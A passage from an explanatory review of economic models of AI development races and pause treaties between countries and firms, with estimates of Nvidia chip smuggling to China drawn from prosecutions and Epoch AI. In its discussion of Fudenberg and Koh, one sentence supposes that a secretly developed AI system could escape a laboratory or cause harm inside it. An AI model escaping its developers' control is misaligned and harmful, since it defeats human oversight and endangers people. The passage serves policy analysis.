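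Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases that had opposite outcomes, but there are too few cases to test it. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own at great speed. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles, compared with its own 40. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race.

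Hidden chips only partly match the private case, in which a state does not know its rival's strength but knows the range of possibilities and weighs them correctly. By contrast, a government that trusts false shipping records underestimates its rival. Rumours of large-scale smuggling could cause the opposite error by persuading a leader that a rival is closer than it is, much as the missile estimates did.

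In the basic model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser's tests add to the danger, which is relevant to a follower that runs a dangerous project in secret. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each benefits less from its own care.

Secrecy looks worse in models where rivals hold back only because they can see each other holding back. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm moves beyond what safety research can handle. The firms may "pace", moving only as fast as safety research does, because each knows that if it sped up, the other would race.

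A delay in observation weakens that threat. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and a firm's progress stays hidden for a year, a firm that breaks away gains a lead worth half a year of full-speed work before its rival can react. When the risk is low enough, the firms race however well they can see each other, and when it is high enough, pacing remains possible at any delay. In between, pacing survives only if the delay is shorter than some critical length, so this is the range where concealed compute does harm.

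Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a firm that stops cannot restart, and that each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If each firm learns only slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster. If each also thinks its rival is likely to be a type that never stops, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second.

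### More racers and a shared hazard

Evasion can also turn a company that lacked the hardware for frontier training into a real competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models how an additional competitor affects the others.

Gan models several AI companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Two forces push the companies to go faster than they would if they decided together.

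The first is a contest for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a large prize but does not guarantee a win. In the main calibration, a company one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with one-third if all three are level.

The second is the shared hazard. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them, so with three companies, each bears only a third of the expected loss caused by its own speed.

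Gan measures the strength of these forces by calculating how much an extra month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a company accepts it. Companies deciding together would need a reduction of 0.25 per cent, just enough to compensate them for waiting. A company in a three-way race would need 8.3 per cent, of which 0.25 percentage points compensate for waiting, 0.5 come from ignoring the harm to the other two companies, and about 7.5 come from the contest.

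| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The 69 months and the 6 per cent are results that depend on these inputs. If the starting probability is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

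Delay reduces risk in the model only if safety knowledge keeps growing while capability research is slow. In the calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If safety knowledge did not grow during the delay, a slower takeoff would only prolong the danger, and neither the racing companies nor a common rule would slow it. A rule that leaves 0.06 per cent of compute for capability research is also close to a complete halt. If the companies would accept a delay of at most 12 months, the best common rule gives a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

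One company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If one company cuts its research to 0.06 per cent of its compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, because they are still competing with each other for the prize and each still takes into account only a third of the hazard it creates. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves. With a smaller prize, the rivals may speed up when one company slows slightly. A voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, since each company would gain by breaking it, and the White House accord does not limit speed.

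A company that secretly evaded a shared rule would improve its own odds in the same way. Gan discusses how such breaches are detected, and how long it takes to respond to them, in a companion paper on restraint between countries.

The model supports the worry that evasion creates new racers, with caveats. Gan's companies are all domestic and have equal compute, whereas a company relying on smuggled chips would probably have less. In the main version, adding a company doesn't change the total hazard if everyone works at the same pace, so the extra risk comes entirely from faster racing. In another version, each company has its own fixed amount of hazard. A new entrant can then lead the others to do less research, but total risk still rises in every case calculated, from one company to five.

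Diverting chips to one buyer leaves fewer for others, at least in the short run. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a similar situation, in which an industry divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if one of them develops AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings forward the date at which AGI is expected, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe if AGI is developed, depending on the size of the market.

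Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams to a race increases the danger, with one exception. In the earlier example, with capabilities between 0 and 2, a third team raises the average probability of disaster from 33 to 50 per cent when capabilities are private and from 42 to 53 per cent when they are public. But if capabilities range from 0 to 6, so that ability matters far more than cutting corners, a third team slightly lowers the probability when capabilities are private, from 3.7 to 3.1 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a third team makes it less likely that a weak team wins.

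### Which changes raise risk

| What evasion changes | Model | Risk rises if | Risk falls or stays the same if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap narrows, and everyone knows it | Armstrong and colleagues | The new gap is smaller than the enmity | The gap is still at least as large as the enmity |
| The follower draws level | Stafford and colleagues | Enmity is moderate, or the follower was too weak to gamble | Enmity is high and the follower was already able to gamble |
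| Public capabilities become private | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Luck plays a large part in who wins | A small lead nearly settles the race |
| Progress stays hidden for longer | Fudenberg and Koh | The hazard is intermediate and the delay passes a critical length | The hazard is so low that firms race anyway, or so high that pacing survives any delay |
| Another equal racer joins | Gan | Two companies become three, or three become four | Four become five, when all are already at maximum speed |

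## A model of secret cheating on an agreement to pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a possibility that the race models discussed so far leave out, which is that a country signs a treaty and then secretly breaks it. Two countries promise to stop making their AI more capable, but either can continue in secret, and both can pay for monitoring that might detect cheating. Gan examines how long such a pause can last before the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

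### The proposal behind the model

Gan offers the result as a test for Plan A, a proposal published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out the plan as a year-by-year scenario and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In that scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments did not act, and the plan delays it to 2040. The two governments agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

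Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes an agreement that does not require either government to trust the other. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all the existing ones, and move both into data centres that each side can audit. The planners estimate that the governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. For the rest, they assume the worst case, in which China hides 1.5 per cent of its compute and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way, so the plan has to achieve its aims before then.

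In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats needs only months. It has much less progress to make than the planners' hidden project, because it only has to pass the point where the leader stopped, whereas that project has to go through an entire intelligence explosion. Gan's follower also secretly runs its whole research programme, rather than a remnant of it. The example pauses AI at an earlier stage, when it can automate machine-learning engineering, and for three years instead of five. Its dates are therefore not forecasts of how long Plan A would last.

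### How long a paused leader stays ahead

The follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at a speed *a*. It also picks up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the gap G then shrinks at the rate

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

The time the follower needs to catch up follows in three steps:

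1. After t months, the gap is G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.
2. The gap reaches zero at the time T* for which e^(δT*) = 1 + δG₀/a.
3. If u stands for δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, then

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u).

The raw lead, G₀/(a + δG₀), is the time the follower would need to close the gap if it kept up its initial speed. The catch-up time, T*, divided by the raw lead is (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u, which is greater than 1 if there is any diffusion.

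Gan takes a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of about twelve from the AI Futures Project. The ratio is then 2, which requires u to be about 3.9, so diffusion provides about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress. If the gap is 100 points, the follower initially gains 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. It has less left to copy as it catches up, so after six months it is still 31 points behind and needs another six months to close the gap.

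The twelve months are therefore an assumption, and the formula's estimate of diffusion, which nobody has measured, depends on it. With the same catch-up time, diffusion's share would be 58 per cent for a raw lead of eight months and 94 per cent for a lead of four. Gan's full model also lets the follower's research speed up over time, but this hardly changes the share.

### Four payoffs and two limits on monitoring

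At each review date, both countries choose whether to pause or secretly advance. Gan gives each of them the same payoffs:

| What happens | Probability of catastrophe | The country's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival does not respond | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

In the model, a country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and it gets half the control if both countries pause or both race. Developing AI lowers its payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. For example, if both pause, each country's payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race if there is no monitoring. Gan chose all these numbers for illustration and says that no evidence guides the figures for survival and control.

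If a country cheats, monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of m a month. Each finding is reliable public evidence of the cheating. After a finding, the other country restarts its own programme, and both countries receive the racing payoff of 1.0. The restart must begin within the response window, w, which is the catch-up time minus the time a restart takes. Gan's main example sets the restart time to zero.

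The lower limit on monitoring comes from deterrence. A cheat escapes detection for the whole window with probability e^(−mw), so its expected payoff is 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw), before the cost of monitoring. Cheating doesn't pay if this is at most 2.5, which requires

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

With a window of 12 months, that is 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to catch a country that cheated continuously.

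Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and a country that refuses to sign gets 1.0 from racing. A country therefore signs only if 2.5 − 27m is at least 1.0, which sets an upper limit of 0.0556 on m. An agreement can satisfy both the upper and lower limits only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

Deterrence in this sense is weak protection. At the lower limit of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, and it holds back only because the 32 per cent chance of ending up in a race outweighs the extra gain. Even if both countries paid for the most monitoring they were willing to, cheating at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either would pay for. A government that regarded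 a single successful breach as intolerable would not sign on these terms. Gan notes that racing remains an equilibrium even after both have signed, so monitoring within the two limits makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Why the response window shrinks

Capabilities don't advance during the pause, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after a year faces the same capability gap as on the first day, but its research is twice as fast.

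| Months since the pause began | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls to the critical window of 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than accept the inspections needed. By month 24, cooperation is worth 0.70 to each country, while racing is worth 1.0. A government that watched only its rival's best models would see no change, because the gap between the two countries' capabilities is the same as on the first day.

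The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window is 3.45 months and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, the 36-month pause is so close to its end that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating country could overtake it. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never sign. The date also depends on how quickly the leader can restart its programme. Cooperation ends at month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and at month 10.9 if it takes two.

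Faster chip production has a similar effect. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. Under the same equations, catch-up time would stop falling if the agreement also froze each country's stock of chips.

Gan also considers an agreement that commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. Catch-up time doesn't change, but pausing becomes safer and therefore worth more. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries are willing to pay for more monitoring. In the example, cooperation then lasts until month 25.5.

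The leader can cheat as well. Gan assumes that a secret advance by the leader would always take 12 months to become decisive. If growing compute shortened that time too, cooperation would end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

### What extra chips do to an agreement

The most direct evidence about extra chips in Gan's paper comes from comparing followers that are all six months behind but have different amounts of compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Because 4.4 months is shorter than the critical window of 6.89 months, the two countries could reach an agreement only if monitoring became cheaper, and halving its cost would be enough.

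The comparison changes both the follower's compute and whether it learns from the leader. The follower with equal compute learns nothing from the leader, and would catch up even sooner if it did. The comparison is also extreme, because the follower in the main example does only as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would support. No plausible smuggling operation would close a gap that large.

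Gan does not calculate the effects of smaller additions, but they follow from the equations. Doubling the follower's compute speeds up its research as much as six months of normal growth would. If the follower starts the pause with twice the compute and the same capability, its catch-up time is 10.25 months, the table's value for month 6. Cooperation then ends six months earlier, at about month 12.9. An extra 10 per cent of compute brings the end forward by about 0.8 months. The follower would need roughly nine times its original compute to rule out an agreement from the first day.

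Gan's paper is not about smuggling, so applying these figures to smuggled chips is an inference. It assumes the follower uses the chips for research rather than to serve customers. Chips that arrived well before the pause would probably also have narrowed the capability gap, which would shorten the catch-up time further.

Smuggling would do more harm if the leader didn't know about it. Suppose that smuggling has secretly doubled the follower's compute, and the two countries set monitoring at 0.0319 findings a month because they think the window is 12 months. The window is actually 10.25 months, so the chance of catching a cheat is 28 per cent instead of 32, and the payoff from cheating is 2.59, compared with 2.5 for complying. Monitoring at 0.0374 findings a month would have deterred cheating, and both countries would have been willing to pay for it, but the leader had no reason to ask for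 it.

Under an agreement like Plan A, the follower's undeclared compute would matter more than its total compute. Most of its chips would be in audited data centres, where it could not easily use them for a secret programme. To cheat, it would have to rely on chips that inspectors had missed, so the response window would shrink only as fast as that hidden stock grew. Gan's assumption that a cheat can use its entire growing stock is therefore pessimistic for a well-audited agreement, but more realistic for one that smuggling or secret production has undermined.

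Chips are also only part of what a follower gains from a leader. Gan uses a 25 per cent cut in the speed of the follower's own research as a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, and finds that it lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Since research speed grows with the square root of compute, such a cut would require removing about 44 per cent of the follower's research compute. Halving diffusion, for instance through better security at the leading laboratories, lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months.

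Countries with equal capability have no such margin, because a country that cheats is ahead at once. An agreement between them can work only if a small lead is not decisive. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead requires 12 months of full-speed progress, but it cannot begin if six months is enough.

### How much a pause would reduce the risk

Gan also simulates the risk of catastrophe, using the same AI Futures Project scenario as in the model of racing companies. If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80 per cent. If both pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, it falls to 27 per cent. If only the leader pauses, it falls to 29 per cent, but the leader can't pause for more than 12 months without letting the follower overtake. Two countries that pause together can pause for longer, and after 24 months the probability is 7 per cent.

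These figures assume that the danger from both countries' AI ends once either country develops AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field, perhaps because that country can use its AI to defend against the other's. If the follower's AI instead remains dangerous until the follower also reaches that stage, the probability of catastrophe is 79 per cent with a 24-month pause and 99 per cent with a race. In that case, the benefit of a pause depends much more on how safely the follower behaves afterwards.

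In this example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader after 12 months. But even if the leader notices nothing and restarts on schedule at month 36, it still finishes first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. Cheating therefore gives the follower a decisive advantage only if it can exploit its temporary lead before the leader finishes.

The catastrophe probabilities in the payoff table are also much lower than the simulated ones. When Gan uses 80 per cent for a race and 2.3 per cent for a 36-month pause, the leader's threat to restart stops being credible. Even after catching the follower cheating, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race that is so likely to kill everyone, and no amount of monitoring deters a follower that knows this. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1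 months, but cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. In a less dangerous scenario, where a race has a 28 per cent probability of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but a pause is worth so little that cooperation ends at month 0.1. The result of 18.9 months therefore depends on payoffs that make a race dangerous enough for the leader to want to avoid it, but not so dangerous that its threat to restart loses credibility.

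### Cheating that always comes to light, but late

In Gan's model, inspectors may never find a secret advance. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two firms may pace their work to match safety research, a breach always becomes known after a fixed delay. The firm that committed the breach still keeps its lead permanently, because its rival cannot exceed the maximum speed of development. The lead brings it higher profits until a disaster occurs, and it must weigh those profits against the danger of the race that follows.

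The longest delay at which pacing can still hold depends strongly on the hazard. The formula gives a maximum delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6, if the hazard is constant once capability exceeds safety and the growth and discount rates are taken from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations.

Greater danger therefore always helps in this model, whereas in Gan's it can remove the threat that sustains an agreement. The models differ in the risk that a lone cheat faces. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm, so a firm that speeds up alone faces the full danger of a race and holds back if that danger is high enough. In Gan's model, a lone cheat faces a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 40 per cent when both sides race, so cheating alone is still attractive. Hidden chips would be a greater threat to an agreement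 if governments believed that a secret project was fairly safe for its owner.

Fudenberg and Koh propose shortening the delay by letting outside evaluators track a company's internal progress before it releases a system. In their model, though, a system earns nothing and poses no danger until it is released. If a secret system could escape a laboratory or cause harm inside it, the system would be dangerous for as long as rivals couldn't see it, so the delay would be more harmful than their results suggest.

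### When inspection is itself a threat

The cost of monitoring in Gan's model includes only the resources it uses. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat that cost as negligible compared with the cost of arming or war. They think the main obstacle to arms control is what else inspectors learn. An inspection to check that a military base holds no banned weapons can also show how to attack the base.

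In the model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter the first state from cheating, but not so much that the second would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. If deterring cheating requires revealing more than that, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed only whether the first state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because that state could allow near-perfect monitoring at no risk to itself.

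Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the United States, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. A state's refusal to open a site to inspectors is therefore poor evidence that it is hiding chips there.

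This would add a second upper limit to Gan's model. For example, if security concerns limited monitoring to 0.04 findings a month, the critical window would rise from 6.89 to about 9.6 months, and cooperation would end within the first year of the pause, however cheap monitoring was.

How severe this problem would be for AI depends partly on evasion. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less threatening when the sites are large, few and separate from other secrets. They contrast plants that produce nuclear material with the work of turning it into weapons, which a state could do quickly at any of many military bases. A declared commercial data centre is more like a nuclear material plant, while chips missing from the records are more like weapons work, because inspectors would have to search wherever a state might have put them, including its most sensitive sites. Smuggling before an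 agreement could therefore make the necessary inspections harder for a state to accept, even if the hidden chips were too few to shorten the catch-up time by much.

Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects that near-term research and policy could reduce the cost of verification and the security concerns about it. In Gan's terms, lower costs would make countries willing to pay for more monitoring, and methods that reveal less would let them safely allow more of it.

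## How many chips have been diverted: court records and statistical estimates

The effect of smuggling depends on its scale, because in the models of races and pauses, a small addition to the follower's compute changes little but a doubling changes a lot. Nobody has a direct count of diverted chips. The clearest admitted quantity is the 1,776 chips that, according to one American company's plea deal, probably reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Most of the gap between these two numbers comes from charges that have not been tried and an assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected.

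### Guilty pleas

Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exporting. Prosecutors said the company and its owner had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that sum would buy more than 5,000 chips, but Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 H100s that the plea deal treats as having reached China. A charge of exporting or trying to export can therefore cover several times as many chips as arrived.

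The second plea is part of a much larger case. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), pleaded guilty in a Manhattan court on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Reuters, 2026). Sun admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (*Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, China Economic Review, 2026). The plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but it does not establish how many servers went to China, and neither report gives a quantity that Sun admitted.

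### The Supermicro charges

The original indictment, from March 2026, charged a Supermicro co-founder, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Sun. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* gives two separate sums that accounts of the case often merge. A company in south-east Asia (Company-1 in the indictment) allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in total in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors expressly say that the scheme diverted servers worth at least $510 million to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

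It is less clear how much of the other $2 billion worth went to China. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth arrived. It converts the full sum into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. A B200 counts as roughly two and a half H100s, so the total is about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same mix, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100-equivalents.

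Prosecutors say the defendants also set out thousands of non-working replica servers for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, after the real ones had gone to China, and later used some of the replicas to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. If this is true, an inspector's count of servers on site is weaker evidence against diversion than it seems.

The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw is awaiting trial, and the Taiwan manager is a fugitive. On 8 December prosecutors added another defendant, Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen who is also a fugitive. *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) alleges that Shao used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for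 customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company.

Some charges involve no known delivery. In a separate case from March 2026, prosecutors allege that three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company for shipment through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed.

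### Megaspeed's missing chips

The estimate of how many chips Megaspeed may have diverted comes from comparing its reported imports with an inventory of its servers. Epoch AI quotes press reporting that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but a growing cloud company can also have chips in transit, in storage or at a site the inventory missed. Epoch AI's estimate of the number that reached China ranges from zero to all 50,000.

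The December charges appear to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). Megaspeed is not a defendant and has said that its business is lawful.

The charges also cast doubt on the total Epoch AI reached in April by adding the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases together. At the time, it believed that Company-1 and Megaspeed were different companies with different suppliers. If some of the Supermicro servers also appear in Megaspeed's import records, the total counts them twice. Both counts may also miss some servers. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the indictment and other press reports, describes an alleged plan to order more than 1,000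 servers for Megaspeed through a Japanese company. At eight chips per server, a common number, that would be more than 8,000 chips, if the servers were ever delivered.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, five days before the new charges. Senators asked about smuggling, Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). In May 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, but he told the senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Oreskovic reports that Huang attributed the problem to leakage from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", which he said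 was difficult for Nvidia to control.

Huang said of Megaspeed that Nvidia had not found evidence of diversion but would find out what had happened, according to Inquisitr. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025. His general admission deserves more weight than his answer about this one large customer because it goes against Nvidia's commercial interest, but it does not help to estimate how many chips have been diverted. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Huang of taking part in diversion.

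### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei evaded the controls at the manufacturing stage. US rules have in effect barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. It matched a die that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei, but TSMC stopped supplying it, and in January 2025 the Commerce Department added Sophgo to its export blacklist.

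Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them by then. He cited unnamed government officials, and no court has tested the number.

Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two such dies and has very roughly three-quarters of an H100's processing power. Two million dies would be enough for a million of these processors, and even if a quarter failed in assembly, the rest would amount to more than half a million H100-equivalents. This one case could be about as large as all the smuggling of finished chips. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases does not include it, and a tally of Chinese production could easily count the finished processors as Chinese-made.

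### Dividing the known cases by a detection rate

Epoch AI estimates the amount of smuggled compute in two ways, one starting from chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other from chips on sale in China. The two results should roughly agree because a smuggled chip has to pass through both stages. Each estimate uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and records the range of resulting totals.

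The first calculation begins with a list of public allegations from 2024 and 2025.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases, including Hao Global | About 28,000 | About 28,000 |
| Total as published | About 157,000 | About 282,000 |

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nine-tenths of the compute on the list, so the total depends heavily on what happened to the servers involved.

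The model then has to allow for smuggling that nobody has exposed. In its simplest form, the calculation is

total smuggled = known amount / share detected.

Epoch AI's central assumption is that journalists and investigators have detected 25 per cent of the diverted compute, with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent. Dividing 282,000 by 0.25 gives about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but the full model's median for this calculation is only 530,000. The main reason is that the model reduces the known amount before dividing it:

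1. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China. The midpoint, three-quarters, is about 106,000 H100-equivalents.
2. It assumes that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. The midpoint is about 55,000.
3. With the 28,000 from the smaller cases, that makes roughly 190,000.
4. It assumes that public reports are about 80 per cent accurate overall, which leaves about 152,000.

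| Share detected | Total from the raw 282,000 | Total from the reduced 152,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The right-hand column is close to the full model, which has a median of 530,000 and a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The remaining difference is presumably because the full model draws each input at random instead of using its midpoint.

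By the same shortcut, the central total rises from 610,000 to about 780,000 if the December charges mean that all of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. It falls to about 430,000 if they mean that those chips were already in the Supermicro count. Both changes are smaller than the effect of lowering the detection rate from 25 to 10 per cent.

The detection rate is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based it partly on the rates it uses for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues that smuggled chips are easier to detect than to intercept, because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but it does not show whether the rate for chips is nearer to 15 per cent or 50. Epoch AI's account is also slightly inconsistent, since a note gives the top of the range as 60 per cent. That would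 raise the bottom figure in the right-hand column from 190,000 to about 250,000.

The range should narrow as investigations finish. If three-quarters of the compute smuggled in 2024 and 2025 went undetected, more cases from those years should emerge. The largest addition in December mostly extends a case that Epoch AI had already counted, which is weak evidence for a higher detection rate. But prosecutors had been working on that case for over a year, and other investigations may still be under way.

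### Counting sellers in China

Selling controlled chips is not illegal in China, so brokers advertise them and reporters can contact the sellers. Epoch AI draws on a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. A month later, *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them. One seller described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and another described an order of 2,000.

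The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 the model uses 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. These ranges are so wide that the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, the number that is as many times larger than the bottom as it is smaller than the top. A simplified version for 2024 goes as follows:

1. The midpoint for the number of sellers is about 75.
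2. The midpoint for annual sales is about 1,560 chips each.
3. Together they would have sold about 118,000 chips.
4. The model assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, because some companies arrange their own imports. Dividing by 0.82 gives about 144,000 chips.

Epoch AI also lets sales vary between sellers, which raises the total because a few very large dealers can outsell dozens of small ones. Fewer reporters counted sellers in 2025, so it uses a wider range for that year, from 20 to 200 sellers. It also allows for much larger dealers between April and July, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips in those months, nearly $400 million of it through a single dealer. For both years together, the sales calculation gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents,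 with a 90 per cent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

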